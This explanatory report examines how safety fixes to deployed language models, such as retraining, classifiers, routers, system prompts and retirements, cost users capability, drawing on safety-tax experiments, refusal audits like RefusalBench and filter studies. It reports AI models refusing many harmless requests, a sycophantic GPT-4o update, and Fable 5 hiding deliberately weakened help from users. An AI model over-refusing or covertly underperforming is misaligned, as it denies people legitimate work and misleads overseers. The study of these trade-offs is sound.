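# When a Safety Fix Makes a Widely Used AI Model Less Useful

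## What a safety fix changes, and what it means to depend on a model

OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies run their language models as services. Most people use them through an app such as ChatGPT, while software firms build products on them through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The model stays on the company's computers, so the company can change or withdraw it long after people have come to rely on it. Some of these changes are meant to reduce harm but can also take away something that other users valued.

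OpenAI ran into this problem in 2025. According to BGR's *ChatGPT Will Soon Roll Back Some Of Its Most Controversial Changes*, the family of a teenager who had died sued the company, and OpenAI admitted to moments when its systems "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations". It restricted how ChatGPT handled emotional conversations. In October its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to relax most of the restrictions. He wrote that they had made the chatbot "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems", in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025). BGR reported that some customers had already cancelled their subscriptions.

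Two weeks after Altman's post, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% seemed unusually attached to the chatbot. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives a figure of 500 million weekly users, of whom 0.15% is 750,000 people. The company estimated that its latest update had cut unwanted responses in such conversations by 65 to 80%, but it did not estimate how many ordinary conversations had got worse.

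Part of the difficulty is that the cases are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the users who show signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would find 630 of the 700 who show these signs, but it would also flag about 10,000 others, roughly sixteen for each correct hit. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI conceded in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of rare cases.

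A safety fix is a change to a deployed model, or the withdrawal of one, made at least partly to reduce harm. The incumbent model is the one people already use and have built habits, products or relationships around. The capability cost is whatever they can no longer get from that model after the fix, whether skill, willingness to answer or manner.

### Five places where a fix can act

Further training changes a model more deeply than other fixes do. It usually shifts all of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. Engineers train a pre-trained model on examples of ideal answers, then run reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's answers and training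 makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. They test many small adjustments separately and merge them into one updated model. Training in one domain can alter answers in others, so someone who only asks about spreadsheets may notice a new tone or a weaker answer, often with no message to explain it.

The provider can undo the training by restoring the earlier version (a rollback). An April 2025 update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, excessively flattering, and the full rollback took about 24 hours. Removing one change from an update that combines several is harder, because the provider has to train and test the model again.

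A separate filter does not change the model. It is usually a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those in a forbidden category. The user sees a refusal or a notice, occasionally because of something they didn't type. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks on Claude Fable 5 also cover files, search results and stored memory. A provider can loosen a filter by degrees, but this takes time. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of rewriting the classifier's rules, consulting experts and retraining, after which biology questions triggered it about 85% less often in the company's tests.

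A router is software that decides which model answers a given message. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI announced that it would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. According to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced in Willison (2025), each switch was temporary and applied to a single message, and ChatGPT named the active model only when asked. A user who missed the announcement would notice a change in style partway through a conversation. A fallback hands a flagged request to another, usually less capable, model, as Fable 5 does with a visible notice. Routing and fallbacks are both easy to reverse because the original model is still running, and the provider only has to change the rule that sends messages elsewhere.

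The quickest fix is to change the standing instructions, or system prompt, which is the text a provider places ahead of every conversation. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's instructions late on a Sunday night in April 2025 and began the full rollback only the next day. Such quick changes can also be risky. In three incidents in 2025, somebody put altered instructions into service for xAI's chatbot Grok, and xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees, Chauvin and colleagues note. Even a routine instruction can lower the quality of a model's responses. In April 2026 Anthropic told its Claude models to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, but broader tests then found a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days, InfoQ (2026) reported. That instruction was meant to make responses shorter, but safety instructions also work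 through the system prompt.

Retirement is the end of access to a model in a given product or application programming interface (API). OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, for example, but left the API unchanged at the time (OpenAI, 2026). A model retired from an app disappears from the menu, while every request to a model retired from an API fails. Users cannot reverse a retirement, but the provider can if it has kept the weights. OpenAI had already brought GPT-4o back once, after complaints in August 2025. Providers announce most retirements in advance. In May 2026, OpenAI gave its o3 model 90 more days in ChatGPT and GPT-4.5 only 30. In a staged withdrawal, the provider removes a model or function in announced steps and checks the effects of each step before taking the next.

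### Four kinds of capability cost

Lost skill means users still get an answer, but a worse one. The 3% drop after Anthropic's brevity instruction is a small example. A larger one affects professional biologists, whose questions on virology or drug design go from Fable 5 to a model with less biological ability. They may receive a competent reply and never learn how much better Fable 5's would have been.

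A false refusal is a refusal of a request that was legitimate and safe to answer. Users notice these quickly. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed users of seven AI assistants and found that content filtering was one of the two most persistent complaints in 329 written comments, alongside made-up facts. However, the definition leaves out some refusals that also hurt legitimate users. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose developers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. A developer's question is legitimate, but the provider may judge the answer unsafe to give to anyone who asks. Refusing to answer is then not a false refusal in the strict sense, but the developer loses just as much as if it were.

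A model's manner is its tone, warmth, reply length and willingness to play along. Changes in manner are the hardest loss to score, because some users like a change that others dislike. As OpenAI wrote in 2025, "A single default can't capture every preference." Experts don't always agree either. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies to distressed users agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. OpenAI treated manner as a real loss when it explained why it had restored GPT-4o. Subscribers had told the company that they preferred the model's conversational style and warmth, and that they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model.

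The fourth kind of harm, a broken downstream product, falls on people who may not know which model they were using. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub, the main public store of software code, for changes that moved an application off a retired model. In one case, an app for identifying dog breeds kept running after its model was gone and returned "Golden Retriever" for every dog. An estimated 82% of the moves came after the shutdown date, though many of these may not have followed a breakage. Of the late moves that human coders checked, they classed 40% as repairs to something in live use and 45% as planned changes with no breakage mentioned. An application that only sent prompts to the model needed a median of 6 new lines of code, while one built on a fine-tuned model, a version given extra training on the customer's own data, needed nearly 700. The retirements Kim studied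 were mostly routine, but a shutdown for safety reasons would break the same code.

### Dependence for work and through attachment

How much these changes hurt a person or firm depends on how heavily they rely on the model they already use, and in what way. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, measured two forms of dependency with six statements each. Agreement with "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions" counts towards instrumental dependency, which is reliance on a model for tasks and judgements. Agreement with "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion" counts towards relationship dependency. Answers from 386 adults in Spain fitted two related but distinct dimensions, as had answers to the earlier English and Arabic versions. A single score for "problematic use"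 would not distinguish someone who drafts contracts with a model from someone who turns to it when lonely. The study cannot show how common either form is, because it admitted only people who used a model almost daily or already felt dependent on one. It also does not treat dependence as a disorder in itself.

The work of switching models adds to both forms of dependence. At work, people adjust their prompts until their current model gives good results, so the prompts become fitted to that model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) calls this the coupling of model and prompt, and describes firms that have to find and adapt to a new model roughly every 12 months. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio took a couple of months to make its first such move, and later cut this to a couple of weeks with a systematic method. Each adjustment improves the user's results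 with the current model but not with its rivals, so after a year some of the current model's advantage comes from the user's own work.

Users become attached in a similar way, through personal history rather than prompts. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that a user who leaves loses the tailored memory and has to start over, and that the loss becomes psychological once the history includes intimate disclosures. The argument is theoretical, but small interview studies offer milder examples. One participant in *One Is Not Enough* (2026) stayed with Google's Gemini for hobbies because teaching another model the same personal details, such as a passion for birds, seemed like too much effort.

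Awan and colleagues, by contrast, call switching costs negligible. In their survey, 82% of 170 active users had used two or more models in the past six months. But they recruited largely through technology forums on Reddit, and nearly four in five respondents used an assistant daily. Keeping a second assistant at hand is also much easier than moving an established practice to it. Wu (2026) makes this distinction in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, a study of the users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o, noting that other models may be available without being workable replacements. Kim's finding that only 8% of migrating applications changed provider is consistent with high switching costs, but it is equally consistent with customers being satisfied with their provider.

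### Snapshots and aliases

Developers can protect themselves from model changes by requesting a snapshot, a fixed, dated version that the provider promises not to change. App users usually can't. Developers can also use an alias, a model name that stays the same while the version behind it may change. When a program sends a request to an alias, the provider's server looks up which snapshot the name currently stands for and passes the request on. The provider can edit that one entry to send every user's next request to a different model, without any change to their code.

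Anthropic's *Models overview* told developers in 2025 that aliases would usually move to a new model version within a week of its release, and recommended fixed versions for live products. OpenAI still offers an alias called "chat-latest", and its *Changelog* records that the alias was pointed at a newer ChatGPT model on 24 November 2026. The GPT-4o label in the ChatGPT app worked similarly, staying the same through five major updates in the model's first year. Developers could reach the ChatGPT version through an alias until OpenAI removed it in February 2026. Wu notes that OpenAI left no dated snapshot of the later GPT-4o. The newest fixed version dated from November 2024.

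A snapshot only partly protects its users from changes. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises fixed weights, even for newer model names without a date, but warns that the router, safety classifiers and sampling software around the model can change. A fix made in a safety classifier therefore reaches snapshot users too. Providers also retire snapshots. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". Its remaining GPT-4o snapshots close on 14 January 2027 after three months' notice, and the schedule lists a replacement but gives no reason for the shorter notice.

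### Telling a safety fix from other changes

A change is a safety fix because of its purpose, and the same mechanism can serve other purposes. A router can protect a distressed user or send traffic to a cheaper model. InfoQ reported that in spring 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code, its programming tool, to cut costs, and that a bug in the change kept erasing the model's record of its own reasoning. The assistant became more forgetful, and users could not tell from using it whether the cause was a cost saving, a bug, or a deliberate restriction.

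Ordinary upgrades make safety fixes even harder to identify, since a new model is often both more capable and safer. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025 as a general improvement, but also credited it with over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. When the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it cited better successors, the 0.1% of users who still chose the model each day, and a wish to concentrate on the models most people use, but did not mention harm. Whether that retirement counts as a safety fix depends on how much the earlier worries influenced the decision, which only OpenAI knows. Companies also have mixed motives for practical reasons, because one update combines many adjustments, and retiring an old model frees staff and computing power whether or not the model was dangerous.

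Outsiders can detect that something changed, but they can rarely tell why. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 API endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve a model, and compared the probabilities that each assigned to its next piece of text. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes at seven providers and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method cannot distinguish a retrained model from new hardware. The researchers asked four of the providers about the changes, but two did not answer and two declined to give details. The method also needs those probabilities, which only 23% of the working endpoints they tried would return. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses text alone to look for providers who secretly substitute a cheaper model, and has to allow for honest providers who adjust settings or default instructions without announcing it.

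A provider can disclose limits that such tests cannot detect. In June 2026, Anthropic stated in its technical documentation for Fable 5 that the model would deliberately give weaker help with some AI development work, in a way "not visible to the user" (Fortune, 2026). According to Willison, Anthropic apologised after an outcry over that passage and replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback.

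## Laboratory experiments: what safety training and filters cost

When a company changes a model already in use, outsiders can rarely tell which adjustment caused which effect. Laboratory studies avoid this problem by using open-weight models, which anyone can download. Researchers give a model safety training, change nothing else, and run the same tests before and after.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, turn the comparison into a formula. Write J(θ₀) for the model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks before safety training, and J(θ) for its score afterwards. The change is

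Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀),

and the safety tax is the size of any drop, max(0, −Δ). A model that goes from 60 to 52 has changed by −8, a tax of 8. One that goes from 60 to 63 has a tax of zero. The measure covers only the tasks in the test. A model could keep all its mathematics, start refusing half of its users' harmless questions about medicine, and still show no tax.

### Why training on refusals can damage other skills

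Ordinary, or "full", training can shift every weight, including those that other skills depend on. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) found that it changed the weights in most layers of a 14-billion-weight model along roughly 40 to 100 independent directions. Earlier research had suggested that one direction, or a handful, largely governs whether a model refuses. Xue and Mirzasoleiman conjecture that the rest of the change is unnecessary and interferes with weights that matter for reasoning.

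They also prove a version of this for a simple linear model that has mastered one task and then trains on another. The two tasks depend on different directions of the input. In the new task's data, the directions used for the old task contain only faint noise, so any weight on them adds a little error. Training to completion removes those weights, and the model ends up at least as bad at the old task as one that always outputs zero. The old skill disappears even though the two tasks never conflict, because the weights behind it don't help with the new task. A real language model is not linear and its safety training stops much earlier, so the theorem explains the direction of the effect but not its size.

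### The 2025 Safety Tax study

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) named the effect in *Safety Tax*. They used s1.1, LIMO and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, three reasoning models with 32 billion weights each. All three were built from the same chat model. Reasoning training had made them better at hard problems but also more likely to answer harmful requests, so safety training was partly a repair of that damage.

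The team trained each model on 1,000 examples, going through them five times, with one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built themselves, every answer to a harmful request consists of the same short thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. SafeChain has long, varied reasoning before the answer. On eight processors the training took only 10 to 15 minutes. The tests were AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH-500 (mathematics problems), plus 1,000 harmful prompts whose answers an automated judge classified. The results for s1.1, in per cent, were:

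| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it. SafeChain halved harmful answers and lowered accuracy by about seven points. The AIME scores deserve little weight because that test has only 30 questions.

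The drop in scores varied between models. On GPQA, DirectRefusal lowered the scores of the other two by about 15 points each. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by one point, though harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. It lowered LIMO's score by eight points without making the model safer, as harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model lost so little because SafeChain's text came from another DeepSeek model and resembled its own.

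Both scores are rough measures. In one example, the judge marked s1.1's answer as harmful because it correctly named a Spanish swear word that a user had asked about. The study would count a refusal there as a gain in safety, although someone learning Spanish would call it a false refusal. In the accuracy score, a refusal to solve a problem counts as a wrong answer. Xue and Mirzasoleiman noticed that fully trained models often refused coding problems unless the test forced them to begin with code. Some of the apparent loss in reasoning may therefore be a new tendency to refuse, which is just as unhelpful to the user but needs a different fix.

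### Three ways to make safety training cheaper

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried to reduce the safety tax by changing far fewer parameters. Xie, Huang and colleagues changed the safety data instead in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), and Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores before and after safety training for models with seven billion parameters. The first four rows come from Xie and colleagues' tests of s1.1, and the last comes from Sun and colleagues' tests of a DeepSeek model. The two groups used different benchmarks, so only rows from the same group are comparable.

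| Safety training | Reasoning or general ability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Full training, original DirectRefusal | 57.8 → 18.5 | 38.3 → 99.5 |
| Full training, rewritten DirectRefusal | 57.8 → 48.7 | 38.3 → 96.3 |
| Few parameters, original DirectRefusal | 57.8 → 58.0 | 38.3 → 38.3 |
| Few parameters, rewritten DirectRefusal | 57.8 → 59.2 | 38.3 → 98.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.5 → 64.8 | 44.0 → 92.8 |

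The method that trains few parameters is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a table of weights W with d rows and k columns, the new table is W + (α/r)BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a fixed scaling number. Training changes only A and B. With r = 1, adapting a 4,000 by 4,000 table, which has 16 million weights, requires training only 8,000 numbers.

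Xue and Mirzasoleiman applied this to three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion weights, using DirectRefusal. Their results, published as plots rather than a table of scores, show that the models were about as safe as after full training and reasoned about as well as before, with small losses in a few cases, such as the largest model's coding. Setting r = 1 was enough. Changing only 16 of the 48 layers, in the middle of the network, worked about as well for mathematics and science as changing them all, and slightly less well for coding.

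The third row of the table conflicts with that success. When Xie and colleagues applied a memory-saving variant of LoRA to the original DirectRefusal data, all three of their main safety scores were unchanged, so the training probably barely affected the model's behaviour. This may be because they used a fifth of Xue and Mirzasoleiman's learning rate. The same variant worked very well with rewritten data.

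LoRA also failed to give a good trade-off on a small chat model without reasoning training, where the skill to preserve was following instructions. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory offers an explanation. In their linear model, the damage to the old skill is at most proportional to

(r − r₀) / D,

where r₀ is the smallest r that can represent the new behaviour and D measures how many directions the old skill is spread over. Reasoning plausibly occupies many directions and instruction-following fewer, so the same excess in r does more harm to the latter. That would be awkward for a provider whose users mostly value an incumbent model for doing as they ask. But one model with 1.5 billion weights is thin evidence, and its small size could also be to blame.

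Xie and colleagues build on Huang's observation about familiar text. Safety examples usually come from another model, and they suspect that imitating that model's style pulls the trained model away from its own way of reasoning. They therefore ask the model to rewrite each example's reasoning and answer in its own words. If a rewrite is too long or comments on the task, they use the original text instead. They then train the model as usual.

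In a test with 600 examples, increasing the share of rewritten ones from none to all raised accuracy from 29.0% to 66.4%. Rewriting prevented a loss of 21 points with the R1-ACT dataset but only three with STAR-1. On the 32-billion-weight version of s1.1, ordinary training lowered the reasoning average from 68.4 to 47.0, while training on rewritten data lowered it only to 60.1, with slightly lower safety. It is unclear why rewriting works, since rewriting DirectRefusal replaces a fixed formula with text that is both more varied and more familiar in style.

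Sun and colleagues train the model by rewarding good answers instead of having it imitate examples. Their method is labelled "verifiable rewards", a term that Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, reserve for rewards that come from a simple fixed function and not from a large model. The mathematics and coding rewards fit that definition because a program checks the final answer or runs the code. The safety rewards do not, because GPT-4o assigns them by grading whether the model's reasoning assesses the risk, whether anything harmful appears, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether a refusal comes with useful advice.

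The method trains the model on safety and reasoning tasks together. At each step, it calculates the changes to the weights that would most improve safety and most improve reasoning. If the two changes partly conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. Sun and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, this eliminates the loss in reasoning caused by safety training. Any remaining loss grows with the square of the step size, so small steps keep it small.

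General ability rose slightly in Sun and colleagues' models with 1.5 and 14 billion weights. They also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. Its share of safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, while its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 86.6 to 85.3. Some losses don't show in the averages. The seven-billion model, for example, dropped from 39.8 to 33.7 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. Other methods also caused small losses in this set-up. Supervised training on STAR-1 lowered the same DeepSeek model's score by about four points, whereas in Xie and colleagues' tests it lowered s1.1's by seventeen. Sun and colleagues' near-zero result is therefore partly due to the choice of model and tests.

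### False refusals after safety training

A model with a low safety tax can still refuse many harmless requests. Sun and colleagues tested their seven-billion-parameter model on three sets of harmless requests. It refused 4.7% before safety training and 47.7% afterwards. They then added harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training and rewarded the model for answering them. This lowered false refusals to 22.3%, while the average on two safety tests fell from 99.0 to 96.1. The safety scores show that the result in the table, with almost no loss of general ability, comes from the version that refused nearly half of the harmless requests.

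Xie and colleagues found the same problem with very little training. Ten DirectRefusal examples raised average safety from 38.3 to 89.3, and they infer that the model could already recognise harmful requests and needed little training to act on that ability. But on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the model went from answering everything to answering about half. A thousand examples gave almost the same result. After training on the full R1-ACT dataset, which also teaches the model to recognise harmless requests, it answered 81%. After training on ten R1-ACT examples, all harmful requests, it answered only 44%. Leaving harmless requests out of the safety data seems to matter as much as the number of examples.

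### Does theory show that a cost is unavoidable?

*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) covers the reverse of a safety fix, in which a developer has a safe model and wants to teach it a new skill without making it unsafe. The developer can mix safety examples into the training, weighted by a number λ, or can keep the new weights within a fixed distance of the old ones.

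For the mixed training, Chen and colleagues assume that the model's log-probabilities stay within bounds and that the model is able to produce exactly the desired answers, both to the safety prompts and to the prompts for the new skill. They then prove that

capability shortfall ≤ λ × (disagreement on shared prompts).

The disagreement is a sum over the prompts that occur in both datasets. A prompt adds more to the sum if it occurs more often in the safety data or if the two datasets' desired answers to it differ more. If the datasets share no prompts, the sum is zero and the model loses none of the new skill. Under the other strategy, if performance changes smoothly near the original weights, safety falls by at most the distance the weights move times the model's sensitivity to such moves. Another formula caps the capability shortfall.

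All the capability results are upper bounds on how much capability a model can lose, so they cannot prove that it loses any. The result for the case with no shared prompts describes training with no loss. It assumes that a model can learn both sets of answers perfectly without one disturbing the other, but Huang and colleagues measured that disturbance. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's linear model does give a minimum loss, both for full training and for LoRA whenever r is larger than the new behaviour needs, but it assumes that training runs to completion with no examples of the old skill.

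The formula still helps identify the hard cases. If a vaccine developer and an attacker type the same question, a model that sees only the question cannot answer one and refuse the other, however it is trained. Chen and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2-7B were consistent with the formula, since the shortfall was smallest for coding data, which overlapped little with the data they wanted to preserve. But their "safety" data were general instructions, such as summarising and reasoning tasks, so the experiments show competition between datasets more than a conflict between usefulness and refusing harm.

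### What a separate filter costs

A filter doesn't worsen the answers it lets through, but it blocks some legitimate requests and uses extra computing power. Anthropic has measured both effects for its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for content that could help with weapons of mass destruction. The company writes rules describing permitted and restricted content, uses a language model to generate examples of each, and trains the classifiers on them.

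In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a prototype that refused far too often for everyday use. An improved version, with rules about chemical weapons, raised refusals on Claude app traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase Anthropic noted was not statistically significant. It also required 23.7% more computing power.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes checks that need much less computing power because they mostly use numbers the model already computes. A simple formula called a linear probe turns those numbers into a suspicion score for every exchange. Only the most suspicious 5.5% go to a separate classifier, and a weighted combination of the two scores then determines whether an exchange is flagged. In December 2025 the team ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It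 flagged 0.05% of requests and used 3.5% of the computing power of the earlier design. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing at about 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals, but the comparison is loose because the two figures come from different models, traffic and rules. When Cunningham and colleagues compared their own version of the earlier design with the new one, the earlier design's refusal rate was 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Two intermediate designs had even lower refusal rates than the new design, at just under 0.04%. The evidence that the new design saves computing is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces refusals.

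An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users a filter affects most. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A research chemist is much more likely to run into such a filter than a novelist, who may never encounter it.

The filter's 0.05% is not directly comparable to the 22% or 48% of harmless requests that Sun and colleagues' models refused, because those requests came from tests designed to provoke false refusals, and ordinary traffic contains few like them. If one request in a thousand were of that kind, refusing half of them would also come to 0.05% of traffic. A provider can adjust a filter without retraining the model. Filters suit topics that a company can define in writing, such as nerve agents, but blocking answers is a poor remedy for a fault of manner like flattery, which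 can appear in a conversation about anything.

### From laboratory models to a company's update

Most of the training experiments used about a thousand public examples and models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Huang and colleagues warn that their results, which come from supervised training, may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Companies also combine many adjustments in one update, and can rework an update that fails their tests before releasing it. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science, code and general knowledge, and leave out much of what users miss, such as a model's warmth or its skill at brainstorming.

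These experiments show that safety training can make a model less capable, and that the loss can range from thirty points to almost nothing depending on the data and method. They can't show whether a particular update to ChatGPT or Claude caused a large loss or almost none, which requires testing the released models. Some of those tests have found that successive versions of Claude refused more often.

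## Audits of commercial models before and after a change

Auditors of a commercial model give the old and new versions the same prompts and compare the answers. They use the same app or API as any customer. They can measure how much capability was lost between versions, but they usually can't tell how much of the loss came from safety training, because the new version may also differ in size, training data and purpose.

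A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so auditors repeat each prompt, keep the settings fixed and score every version by the same rule. The average score can still hide losses. If a new version solves ten tasks that the old one failed and fails ten that the old one solved, the average stays the same, but the new version is worse for anyone who relied on the second ten. Researchers call each of these new failures a negative flip.

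Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, made the design well known in 2023 with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In their first results, accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The share of the model's programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%, and the share of sensitive questions it answered fell from 21% to 5%.

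Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the first two results did not show a loss of ability. Every number tested was prime, and they argued that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "not prime", so the scores reflected a change in the model's usual answer. The June version had also begun to put formatting marks around its code, which the test left in when it tried to run the program. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou added non-prime numbers, accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, which is about what guessing would give. The code result was largely due to formatting, but a developer whose software ran the output directly would still have found it broken.

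### Three versions of Claude Opus on the same biology prompts

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) used the design to study refusals. In May 2026 they tested 19 models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, on 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts form 47 groups of three, and within each group the task stays the same while the target changes. In one group the task is to design a protein that binds tightly to another protein. The harmless version names a human protein, the borderline version one from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the "dual-use" version a bacterial toxin that the US government controls. Dual-use research could serve both beneficial and harmful ends.

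The team sent each prompt to each model five times, with a short instruction to act as a helpful computational biology assistant. Three AI judges from companies unrelated to the model under test labelled each answer, and the team used the majority label. The table gives the percentage of answers labelled as refusals.

| Target of the task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human protein (harmless) | 32.9 | 33.3 | 76.6 |
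| Protein from a dangerous pathogen (borderline) | 91.9 | 91.5 | 96.2 |
| Toxin or protein from a tightly controlled pathogen (dual-use) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Versions 4.5 and 4.6 were practically identical. Weidener and colleagues counted a prompt as refused if most of its five responses were refusals. By that measure, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. If changes in both directions were equally likely, the chance of all 23 going the same way would be about one in four million. Among the individual responses, 112 changed from answers to refusals and one changed from a refusal to an answer.

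Of the 23 prompts, 21 concerned human proteins and are straightforward negative flips. The other two asked for code to analyse data on dangerous pathogens. Eight of the 21 asked for binding proteins, five for entirely new proteins, and only two for a prediction of a protein's structure. The pooled results for the four Claude models in the study showed a similar pattern. For human proteins, the models refused 10% of structure predictions and 84% of enzyme designs. A researcher who used Claude to interpret proteins would have noticed the change much less than one who used it to design them.

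### Youden's J

Weidener and colleagues summarise each model with Youden's J, a measure from medical testing:

J = (share of dangerous requests refused) − (share of harmless requests refused).

J is 1 for a model that refuses every dangerous request and no harmless one, and 0 for a model that refuses both kinds at the same rate, even if it refuses everything. On a test with ten dangerous and ten harmless requests, an old version that refuses eight dangerous requests and one harmless one has a J of 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A new version that refuses all ten dangerous requests but also six harmless ones has a J of 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. The new version refuses more dangerous requests but is worse at telling them apart from harmless ones.

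When the dual-use prompts were treated as the dangerous group, J fell from 0.667 for Opus 4.6 to 0.234 for Opus 4.7. xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest score in the study, 0.787, and refused 82% of the dual-use prompts and 3% of the harmless ones. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 0.038 because it refused nearly everything, more than any other model.

J gives a percentage point of missed danger the same weight as a percentage point of false refusals. A company worried about engineered pandemics might reasonably give missed danger a hundred times more weight. No such weighting would favour Opus 4.7 over its predecessor in this test, because both models refused the same share of dual-use requests.

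### Whether the test could have shown a benefit

That share could not have risen, because all three versions had already refused the dual-use prompts in all 235 trials. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 control prompts that any well-aligned model ought to refuse. They are requests for usable procedures to make something more harmful, with no stated medical or defensive purpose. All three versions refused them in all 75 trials. When the old version already refuses every prompt in both sets, the comparison can show that a stricter successor is less useful but not that it is safer.

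Weidener and colleagues conclude that the tightening brought "no corresponding gain in harmful-request detection". Their data support this only for openly worded requests that Claude was already refusing. They did not test requests that people disguise or split into innocent-looking parts to get dangerous help. If Anthropic tightened Opus 4.7 to resist such attacks, these results would not show the benefit.

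The dual-use prompts are also an imperfect stand-in for dangerous requests. A protein that binds a toxin could lead to an antidote, and these prompts, unlike the control set, come with a legitimate research context. Refusing all of them counts as perfect detection, although some of those refusals may be mistakes. For some models, J depends heavily on which set is treated as dangerous. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of the dual-use prompts but 96% of the control set, so its J is 0.13 using the dual-use prompts and 0.92 using the control set. For the Claude models, both definitions give the same result.

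A second benchmark, BioTIER, tests for both kinds of error with a wider range of questions. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, 15 experts wrote its 542 prompts by hand. Models should refuse 249 for everyone and 149 for everyone except verified researchers, and should always answer the remaining 144. Across 52 models, refusal rates for the dangerous prompts ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. Almost every model answered almost all of the harmless prompts, and none refused more than a quarter of them.

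In RefusalBench, by contrast, Opus 4.7 refused 77% of the harmless prompts. RefusalBench consists of requests for step-by-step design protocols, while BioTIER covers biology more generally. Most of the false refusals SecureBio found were for questions close to a dangerous topic. Neither set is a sample of ordinary biologists' requests, and a protein benchmark cannot show whether software developers' complaints about Opus 4.7 were justified.

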